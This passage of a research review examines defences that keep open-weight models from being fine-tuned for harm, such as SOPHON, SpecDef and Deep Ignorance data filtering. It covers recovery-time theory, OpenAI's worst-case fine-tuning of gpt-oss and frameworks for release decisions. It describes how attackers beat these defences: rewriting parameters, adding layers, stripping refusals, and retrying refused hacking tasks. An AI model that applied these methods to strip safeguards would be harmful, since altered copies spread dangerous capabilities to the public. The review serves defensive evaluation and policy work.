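Hong and colleagues compared SOPHON with four non-transferable methods using 15 attacks, grouped by the data available to the attacker. Four attacks used labelled pictures from the restricted domain, five used pictures from the original domain, and six used unlabelled pictures from the restricted domain. The table shows the best restricted accuracy from the first group alongside the results of the other two groups. For comparison, an ordinary classifier trained only on the original domain scored 65.7%.

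| Defence | Labelled restricted pictures | Original-domain pictures | Unlabelled restricted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 37.8% | 44.3% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 15.9% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 53.3% | 63.7% | 42.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 58.4% | 60.6% | 43.6% |
| SOPHON | 72.9% | 60.1% | 56.7% |

CUTI-domain has by far the strongest result in the first column, where the attacker has the most useful data. But two attacks that use less information raised its accuracy to more than 60%, almost as high as an ordinary classifier's. A defender who tested only the most obvious attack would have chosen CUTI-domain and missed these failures.

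The 15.9% may reflect a failed attack more than a strong defence. When the attacker fine-tuned the whole CUTI-domain model on labelled pictures, accuracy fell to 8.8% in the restricted domain and 10.1% in the original one, about chance in both. The training had evidently broken the model, and a real attacker would try other settings. The attack results do not include an unprotected model fine-tuned the same way, which would have helped to show whether the defence or the settings caused the drop.

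The highest scores in the original-domain column all came from TransNTL, an attack designed for non-transferable models. Four ordinary ways of fine-tuning on the same pictures hardly changed the restricted accuracy of NTL, CUTI-domain or CUPI-domain. This is a good reason to test a defence with an attack designed by someone who understands it, as well as with a search over ordinary settings.

The attack results come from one pair of datasets and one type of network. The attacker's pictures came from the training set, so the defences may have been trained on them. That should have made the defender's task easier, which makes the failures more convincing, but the few low scores are weak evidence that the defences would resist fine-tuning on new pictures.

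### Weaker attackers

A defence that fails the full procedure may still work against the attacker it was built for. Hossain and colleagues tested this by limiting an attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, closer to what some of the defences were designed to withstand. They also tuned the settings of each defence. Once tuned, Booster, which trains a model so that one step of harmful training achieves less, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. After the full-strength LoRA attack, every defence in this experiment had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

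A modest defence could also help against accidental damage. CRL trains a model to represent harmful and harmless text differently. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. Against malicious attacks, the protected and unprotected models both averaged 0.85. CRL might be worth using for a developer who mainly wants to stop honest customers from weakening a model's safety by mistake, as long as nobody presents it as protection against an attacker.

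## What can be proved about resistance to fine-tuning

Tests cover only the attacks that somebody ran, but a proof could also cover untried attacks by showing that every attack in a stated family needs at least a certain number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues, who developed SpecDef, wrote in February 2026 that no existing defence had a theoretical guarantee.

### Recovery time

In October 2026, members of the same group set out what such a guarantee would need. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, first fix an attack protocol, A. It specifies which parameters the attacker trains, the optimizer, the learning rates and how the attacker samples the data. The recovery time is the number of steps until the loss on the attacker's data, averaged over the randomness in the attack, is no higher than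 a threshold ε:

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε

Here θ is the released weights and θ_t is the weights after t steps. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. An individual run can succeed sooner than τ, because the definition averages over runs.

A guarantee against one attack is a number B that is no higher than τ(θ; A). A guarantee against a family of attacks can be no higher than the shortest recovery time in the family:

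B ≤ min over A in the family of τ(θ; A)

Suppose three attacks need 5,000, 800 and 40 steps to succeed. A developer could guarantee 5,000 steps against the first attack, but only 40 against all three. Adding attacks to the family can lower this guarantee but never raise it.

The definition counts only training steps, so it leaves out any work the attacker does beforehand, such as rewriting the model. A guarantee about the attacker's total effort would have to include that work.

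Most theorems about training are meant for people who want it to succeed. They give an upper bound on the number of steps training needs to reach its goal. An attack may need far fewer steps, so a large upper bound doesn't guarantee resistance.

Other theorems concern the defender's own training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* bounds the relative error of the first-order shortcut, for small learning rates, by roughly

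η · (M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train))

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's. Simulating the whole attack removes only the second term. A low bound means that defenders are adjusting the weights in nearly the right direction, but they can't use it to work out how many steps an attacker will need.

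### Condition numbers

Several attempts at a guarantee start from the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian describes. The Hessian's largest singular value, σ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its smallest, σ_min, is that in the shallowest. The condition number κ is σ_max / σ_min. The loss is shaped like a round bowl when κ is close to 1 and like a long, narrow valley when κ is large. The learning rate has to stay below about 2/σ_max, or the steps overshoot the valley's steep sides. At that rate, progress along the valley floor can be slow.

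For a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction, a standard result for plain gradient descent is

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

where θ* is the best set of weights and θ_0 is the starting point.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* uses κ to define a protected model. The attacker in its theory leaves a linear feature extractor θ unchanged and trains a linear classifier on the features by gradient descent, with squared error as the loss. If the rows of X are the harmful inputs, the attacker's Hessian is

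H = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

A protected model must make κ much larger for the harmful task than it is on the raw inputs. For the permitted task, κ must be no larger than on the raw inputs, and performance must stay about the same.

A feature extractor can raise κ for one dataset and lower it for the other only if the datasets' main directions of variation don't line up in the same order. H depends on the inputs but not their labels, so a defender can't use this method to block one task and permit another on the same images.

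The researchers tested the method on house sales, treating prediction of the sale price as the harmful task and prediction of the plot size as the permitted one. The two tasks used houses from different planning zones. Protection raised κ about 19-fold for the harmful task and cut it to about a twentieth for the permitted one. When they tried only to raise κ for the harmful task, it rose 90-fold for that task but also 72-fold for the permitted one.

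The method was also tested on two image networks that the theory does not cover, with recognising car models as the harmful task. On ResNet-18, κ for that task rose 2.4-fold and accuracy in the original domain fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a vision transformer, κ rose 7.9-fold and accuracy in the original domain rose from 81.8% to 82.8%.

The definition covers a weak attacker, who can't change the features and uses only gradient descent. In the linear setting, Newton's method would find the best classifier in one step, whatever the condition number.

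Nguyen and colleagues point out that, even for gradient descent, the standard result is only an upper bound, so training can be slow when κ is large but doesn't have to be. As a two-parameter example, let the loss be ½(100x² + y²), so that κ is 100, and let the learning rate be 0.01.

| Starting point | Initial loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 | 50 | The loss reaches zero in one step |
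| x = 0, y = 1 | 0.5 | The loss takes 230 steps to fall by 99% |

Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound. Let the gap be the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. For κ above 2 and learning rates from 1/(κσ_max) up to 2/σ_max, each step satisfies

gap after ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ · gap before − (η − 1/(κσ_max)) · (1 − 1/κ²) · ‖∇L‖²

When κ is large, the first term nearly equals the whole gap. The second term, which is subtracted, grows with the gradient and the learning rate. For the second starting point in the table, the bound after one step is 0.475, close to the real loss of 0.490. For the first starting point, the gradient is so large that the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A defender therefore needs small harmful gradients as well as a large κ.

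Applying the bound to each step of an attack and adding up the amounts it subtracts gives a bound for the whole attack. Nguyen and colleagues' summed formula leaves out the gradient at the released weights, but the sum must include it because the first step starts there. The later gradients are harder for a defender to control because they depend on where the attack takes the model.

The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and an attacker who uses the whole dataset at every step. Neither assumption fits how language models are usually fine-tuned, and Nguyen and colleagues leave training on small batches to later work.

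Their experiments still support the emphasis on small gradients. In a hosted setting where 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time. Enlarging the condition number reduced this to 20.1%. Flattening the harmful loss, which makes its gradients smaller, reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both, as BECON does, reduced it to 3.7%.

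Rosati and colleagues argue that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to work, because the attacker can use a higher learning rate. BECON's results in the open setting are consistent with this. The protected model gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time after an attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but 34.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 47.9% at 10⁻⁴.

### SpecDef and the smoothness constant

Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to slow an attacker who uses gradient-based training. The first is to trap the model in a local minimum with a high loss, which is how the SOPHON and task-blocking papers describe their protected weights. Rosati and colleagues object that such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and that an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training. The second is to move the released weights far from any that do the harmful task well, but pre-trained weights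 already lie close to good weights for many tasks. They chose the third, which is to raise the curvature of the loss.

Their theory uses the smoothness constant, L, which limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. L is at least as large as σ_max. If d is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, the numbers of steps in the standard theorems are

plain gradient descent: L² · d² / ε²

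Nesterov's method: √(2L · d² / ε) − 1

Nesterov's method is a faster version of gradient descent, and its formula assumes a convex loss. In the first formula, ε is the target size of the gradient, while in the second it is the target for the remaining gap. If the defender makes L 10,000 times larger, the result of the first formula grows 100 million-fold and that of the second about 100-fold.

SpecDef raises L by increasing singular values of the weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. In the main tests it multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by a number α, and new layers cancelled the effect.

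Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight, which multiplies its input by 1. SpecDef replaces that weight with two, α followed by c = 1/α. The output is the same, but a small change in c now affects it α times as much, and the curvature of the loss in that direction is α² times as large. With α = 1,000, the highest stable learning rate for plain gradient descent falls a million-fold. At that rate, the rest of a larger network would hardly learn.

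Adam has a similar problem, although it gives each parameter its own step size. If α is 10⁶, c is 10⁻⁶. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Adam's first step changes c by about ten times c's value, which ruins the output.

Rosati and colleagues prove that stretching a weight matrix raises a lower bound on the curvature. The bound also depends on the neighbouring layers and on how well the stretched directions align with the directions of those layers. If the alignment is poor, the bound is weak, and the defender has to stretch more directions or more layers.

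The link from curvature to recovery time is weaker. Both formulas above give a number of steps that is sufficient for the attacker, but an attack on a particular model may need fewer. In a LoRA attack on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, the unprotected version took 580 steps to reach the target score of 60% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. With α = 1,000, the runs stopped after 16 steps on average, with an average score of 67%, although at least one of the three runs had collapsed. A moderate increase in curvature therefore probably helped the attacker. With α = 10,000, every run collapsed. The theory supports the general approach, but a defender must still find a high enough α by experiment.

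### The limit theorem

The February paper also shows that this kind of protection has a limit. Its first theorem on the subject covers networks with bounded inputs and activation functions that don't greatly amplify signals. To raise the curvature of such a network without limit while keeping its outputs the same, a defender has to work through the weight matrices.

The second theorem shows how many layers an attacker needs to add to undo this. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. An attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) · n linear layers, without changing what the model computes. Making the model at most k times as deep therefore shrinks the defender's advantage to its k-th root. If M is 1,000,000, three times as many layers are enough to reduce it to 100, and six times as many are enough to reduce it to 10.

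This makes it hard for the defender to win by choosing a larger α. When Rosati and colleagues protected a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attacker needed two extra layers to defeat α = 10⁶ and three to defeat α = 10⁹. When they protected every layer of a much smaller model, the attacker had to make it about 4 times larger at α = 10⁵, 6 times larger at 10⁶ and 10 times larger at 10⁷. At α = 10⁷, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. SpecDef had already more than doubled the size of this model, from 360 to 876 million parameters, and honest users would also have to run the layers it added.

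The theorem applies to attackers who understand the defence and can train a larger model. Rosati and colleagues prove it for simple feed-forward networks and extend it to other common designs under further assumptions. The theorem is about singular values and doesn't directly give a recovery time, but in their experiments the attacks worked again once the singular values were low enough. It doesn't rule out defences that don't depend on slow training, such as Russinovich's false answers.

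For security against motivated attackers, Rosati and colleagues therefore suggest looking at other tools, such as encryption and hardware that can prove which software it is running.

*Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, July 2026) has the narrower aim of slowing training only on particular kinds of data. Its guarantees are "finite-sample", meaning that they hold when the defender has only a limited number of examples. According to the October paper, the guarantees from both February and July depend on specified assumptions about the attack. A developer would therefore need to check whether those assumptions allow the attacker to rewrite the model first.

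### Keeping the knowledge out: Deep Ignorance

A defender can also try to keep harmful knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker has none to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pre-training data. They expected that an attacker would then have to teach the model the subject from scratch, rather than recover knowledge that a defence had only hidden.

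O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on biological hazards. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In that final stage, a weaker filter passed the suspicious documents to a small classifier, which allowed some of them back in. The weaker filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

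The attacker trained for two epochs on scientific text about biological hazards, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Across all the attacks, including some that changed the model's internal states, the filtered models resisted best in all but one comparison. O'Brien and colleagues report that these models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences.

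Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

These are strong results, but they were tested against only four fine-tuning attacks, two that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA, all at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The strongly filtered model recovered much sooner in later relearning tests by Rosati and colleagues, which used a slightly higher learning rate.

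The filtered models could still use information in the prompt and did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when they could read the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### The same model in different parameters

Rosati and colleagues challenged the filtering result in October 2026, arguing that recovery time depends on how the developer parameterizes the model as well as on what the model has learned.

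A model that computes a · b · x gives the same outputs with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 8 and b = 1/8, but with a very small learning rate, the second version starts learning about 32 times faster. This is because a gradient step then changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 64 for the second.

Large language models can also compute the same outputs from different parameters. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the strongly filtered and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models in this way, without extra training or data. They fine-tuned each version on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, for 293 steps of plain gradient descent on small batches. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

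| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the filtered model's disadvantage of about ten points disappeared after rewriting. The unfiltered model could also be made to look more resistant than the filtered one without removing any data. Comparing the two models as released therefore provides weak evidence that the missing knowledge caused the difference.

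Rosati and colleagues go further and call the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Their own figures don't fully support this. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge, rewriting only narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only three runs, it is hard to know whether the remaining gap is real.

The comparison is also between a filtered model rewritten to learn faster and an unfiltered model as released. A guarantee against a family requires testing each model under the rewriting that makes it learn fastest, and the unfiltered model might also have learned faster if it had been rewritten. The attacks differed too, since O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for about 10,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues draw a conclusion that is easier to defend because it is limited to these runs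 and this budget.

### No information, one step

The theoretical part of the October paper examines whether removing information could by itself guarantee a long recovery time. It uses mutual information, which also motivated RepNoise, to measure how much the weights reveal about a particular set of harmful data and how much the model's internal representation reveals about the right answers. Filtering can bring the first measure to zero, and a perfect method for removing a capability would do the same for the second.

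Rosati and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the output's information about the right answer and the weights' information about the harmful data are both zero. The input X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the right answer Y equals X. The model outputs aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and reveals nothing about Y. The developer can also keep a at zero while training other parameters on safe data, so the weights reveal nothing about the harmful data.

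The attacker's loss is ½(aX − X)². Since X² is always 1, this equals

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient is a − 1, which is −1 at the released value. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

a_new = 0 − 1 · (−1) = 1

The model now gives the right answer every time, so the recovery time is one step for any threshold between 0 and ½. A guaranteed minimum recovery time based only on mutual information would be the same for every model with zero mutual information, including this one, so it could not exceed one step.

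The example works because the input already contains the answer in a usable form. A filtered language model could be in a similar position, since ordinary biology may provide much of what it needs to learn dangerous biology.

Removing all information about the answer doesn't imply fast recovery either. If a model with parameters a and b outputs abX, the developer can remove that information by releasing it with a = 0 and b = 1, or with both at zero. The first version recovers in one step. In the second, both gradients are zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the model. An attacker could still get around this by changing the values slightly before training.

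Experiments on small language models suggest the same. Rosati and colleagues first removed a capability from BERT-Tiny by further training. In one test, the resulting model took 280 steps to recover the capability, but only 25 after they changed its parameters in a way that left its outputs the same. Never having learned a task did not guarantee slow learning. Without the parameter change, recovery took an average of 252 steps across three runs, while a model that had never learned the task took only 75, although it was also worse at the task the defender wanted to keep.

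Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and removing capabilities can still be useful, because either can raise the attacker's initial loss or change the model in ways that slow an attack. They object to treating the absence of information as a guarantee. A guarantee would have to limit how much progress any permitted attack can make, from the released weights through every later step, including attacks that begin by rewriting the model.

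The results cover different attackers:

| Result | What it establishes | Attacker covered | Outside the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* | When a defender can raise κ for one dataset and lower it for another | Someone who trains a linear classifier on fixed linear features by gradient descent | Changing the features; Newton's method |
| Nguyen and colleagues' lower bound | How much of the gap must remain after each step | Someone who uses gradient descent on the whole dataset, with a limited learning rate and a strongly convex loss | Small batches; the loss of a real language model |
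| Rosati and colleagues, step formulas | How many steps are enough, given L | Someone who uses gradient descent or Nesterov's method on the model as released | Faster success on a particular model; rewriting |
| Rosati and colleagues, limit theorem | How many extra layers undo the increase in singular values | Someone who understands the defence and can train a larger model | Defences that don't rely on slow training |
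| Rosati and colleagues, mutual information | That zero information alone can't guarantee more than one step | Any family of attacks that includes plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 | Guarantees that also limit how the model learns |

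## Using the result in a decision to release a model

Tests and theorems about resistance cover one attacker working on one protected model. A developer deciding whether to publish that model also has to consider what else the attacker could use and who might share an altered copy.

### The attacker's other options

An attacker who can get a harmful model in several ways will normally take the cheapest. If the resulting models are equally good, the attacker's cost is

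min(c_protected, c_other, c_shared, c_scratch)

The four terms are the costs of breaking the protected model, fine-tuning an unprotected one, downloading a copy that someone else has altered, and training from scratch. A defence raises only the first. Suppose breaking the protected model costs $5,000 and fine-tuning an equally capable unprotected model costs $50. The attacker pays $50, the same as without the defence.

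Attackers can choose from plenty of capable open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all from Chinese developers. A US company that protects its own model has no control over these models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

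Attackers can also share their work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor: ordinary users who don't modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model's developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download. According to the think tank Centre for Future Generations, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with refusals removed have appeared since its release.

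If 1,000 people each have a 0.5% chance of breaking a defence, and their attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because everyone faces the same defence, but a popular model will attract many attempts.

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. If somebody finds a better attack a year later, it will work on every copy already downloaded, and publishing a stronger version won't change those copies. A developer who is unsure about a test result can wait, because a closed model can still be released later.

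### When protection still helps

Protection against accidental damage is useful even when unprotected alternatives exist, because an honest company has usually picked the model for reasons unrelated to its protection. A defence can also stop people with little skill or determination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But a defence is less useful against casual users once a copy without the safeguards is easy to find. Someone who wants deepfakes of a neighbour still has to train on her pictures, but can start from a model that someone else has unlocked.

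Delay is most valuable when a model is more capable than every other open model, because attackers then have no equally good substitute. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses first.

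Current defences probably can't delay harmful fine-tuning for long. The 17-hour attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models was long for a test, but 17 hours gives a hospital little time to repair its software. A developer who counts on delay should estimate it both in training steps and in days or weeks of an attacker's work, including collecting data and finding good settings.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

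Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not afford to build a comparable model from scratch.

They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. One version learned only to stop refusing. For biology, they trained another version to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and internal datasets. In early experiments, the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they used another model, o3, to insert errors into real protocols for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles in a simulated computer terminal.

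The comparison models were o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to stand in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
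| Other open models | The most capable in general, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on long written answers, worse at correcting protocols | No human baseline |

Results from outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, were slightly less favourable. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

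After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

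Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They compared gpt-oss with other open models but fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much risk it added. However, they accept that their datasets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

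METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. The most important disagreement was about the standard for success. OpenAI's argument relied on o3 falling below the "High" capability level in its safety framework, but OpenAI did not publish the criteria for that level. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

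OpenAI had reduced several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The case for release was therefore that even a successful attacker would gain little. This argument gets weaker as models improve. In AISI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach the "High" level, and suggest that developers will then need methods that stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

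At least one other developer, Thinking Machines, has since reported a test of this kind. It trained its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. It reports that the altered models gave attackers no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Thinking Machines says its fine-tuning study was meant to find worst-case capabilities, but it describes training only for compliance, while OpenAI also trained for skill in the dangerous subjects. Thinking Machines published no scores for the altered models, so outsiders can't check how close they were to existing open models.

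### What the guidance asks for

Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for altered versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Publish the weights |
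| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable risk | Suspend or postpone release |

A defence can help a model qualify for the green zone only if it makes the altered versions less dangerous. Evidence that the released model refuses harmful requests is not enough. Under the framework, estimates of the remaining risk should also carry wider uncertainty for open models, because reviewers can easily mistake a weak safeguard for a durable one. The zone definitions don't specify how many training steps a safeguard must withstand, so the developer has to decide.

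Comparing a model with existing ones is part of the process, but both the framework and Wallace and colleagues recognise that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Developers should therefore also set a limit on absolute risk. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after further evaluation.

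Casper and colleagues treat resistance to tampering as one of five areas of work, alongside filtering training data, testing altered models, releasing in stages and tracing copies after release. They list 16 unsolved technical problems across these areas. A developer who follows their approach would use a defence against tampering as one of several safeguards.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. Researchers might have to prove who they are before downloading a riskier model, much as they do for medical data from UK Biobank, while others could experiment on a controlled server without receiving the weights. The paper found no commonly adopted standard for assigning models to tiers, so one company could withhold a model while another published something similar. It also calls TAR promising, although Qi and colleagues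 had already shown how often it failed, so a developer should check such recommendations against newer tests.

Official rules leave much of the decision to release a model to developers. In the US, an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that the reviews exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for the reviews.

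The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. According to the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, developers of open models that pose systemic risk are expected under the code to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This gives companies that adapt models a reason to test their own versions but will hardly influence an anonymous attacker. Özcan and colleagues found no UK rules specifically for advanced open-weight models in July 2025.

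In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends adversarially fine-tuning a model and testing its performance before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers rarely describe potential attackers in enough detail. "A malicious user" could mean a teenager with a gaming computer or a state laboratory, and the same test result would have different implications for each.

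### The cases for openness and caution

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter signed by hundreds of companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves or depending on a single supplier. They accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix more problems when they can examine a model directly. Closed models can also be breached or misused, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

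Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes banning open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He is concerned about open models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

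Much of the disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ by subject. A company can repair a software flaw soon after a model finds it, but Amodei argues that an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a defence against it would take years to produce and distribute. The letter's signatories base their argument about defence mainly on cybersecurity, where it is stronger.

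Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that people use with open ones. A defence that blocks only harmful fine-tuning would appeal to both, because honest users could still adapt the model. Blocking all fine-tuning would remove much of what the signatories value.

### A worked release note

A developer can make a test result easier to use by publishing it in a fixed format. The example note below uses invented figures for Marlin-8B, a fictional language model with 8 billion parameters.

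| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Restricted task | Answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology |
| What counts as a successful attack | At least 60% accuracy on questions the attacker did not train on, with general ability no more than 10% below the unprotected model's |
| Adversary covered | A skilled developer who has the weights, knows how the defence works, can use four data-centre processors and trains on public scientific text |
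| Tested budget | Three attack methods with 40 settings each, then five repeats of the ten strongest settings, for a total of 170 runs of 5,000 steps |
| Cost of testing | About $200 per run, or $34,000 in total, at $3 per processor-hour |
| Accuracy as released | 27% with protection, 52% without |
| Fastest successful attack | 1,800 steps with protection (six hours, about $72), 40 steps without |
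| Repeated runs | 9 of 50 succeeded |
| Effect on honest users | General ability fell from 45% to 44%, and the model learned three harmless tasks as well as the unprotected version did |
| Alternatives | An unprotected open model of the same size scores 63% as released |
| Not claimed | Resistance to longer training, pruning, merging or rewriting the weights; protection when the attacker supplies a textbook in the prompt; protection of any other subject; safety once someone shares an altered copy |

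In these tests, the fastest attack on the protected model took 45 times as many steps as the fastest attack on the unprotected one. A real attack would cost about $72 if the attacker already knew the best settings, and up to the price of a long search if they did not. The protected model's low accuracy at release does not show that the knowledge is gone, since several attacks brought it back.

The line about alternatives matters most for this decision. An attacker who wants this ability can download the other model and skip the fine-tuning, so Marlin's defence does little to reduce the overall danger. For the same reason, publishing Marlin probably adds little danger on this task. The developer should also fine-tune the other model before relying on that comparison.

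If there were no such alternative, the defence would still be too weak to justify release on its own, because a skilled attacker can obtain the six hours of computing needed to break it. The reviewer should then assume that somebody will do so and share the result. The decision would depend on how much harm people could do with the most capable altered version from the tests. A multiple-choice score of 60% isn't enough to determine that, so the developer would need to test that version on realistic tasks before publishing the weights.
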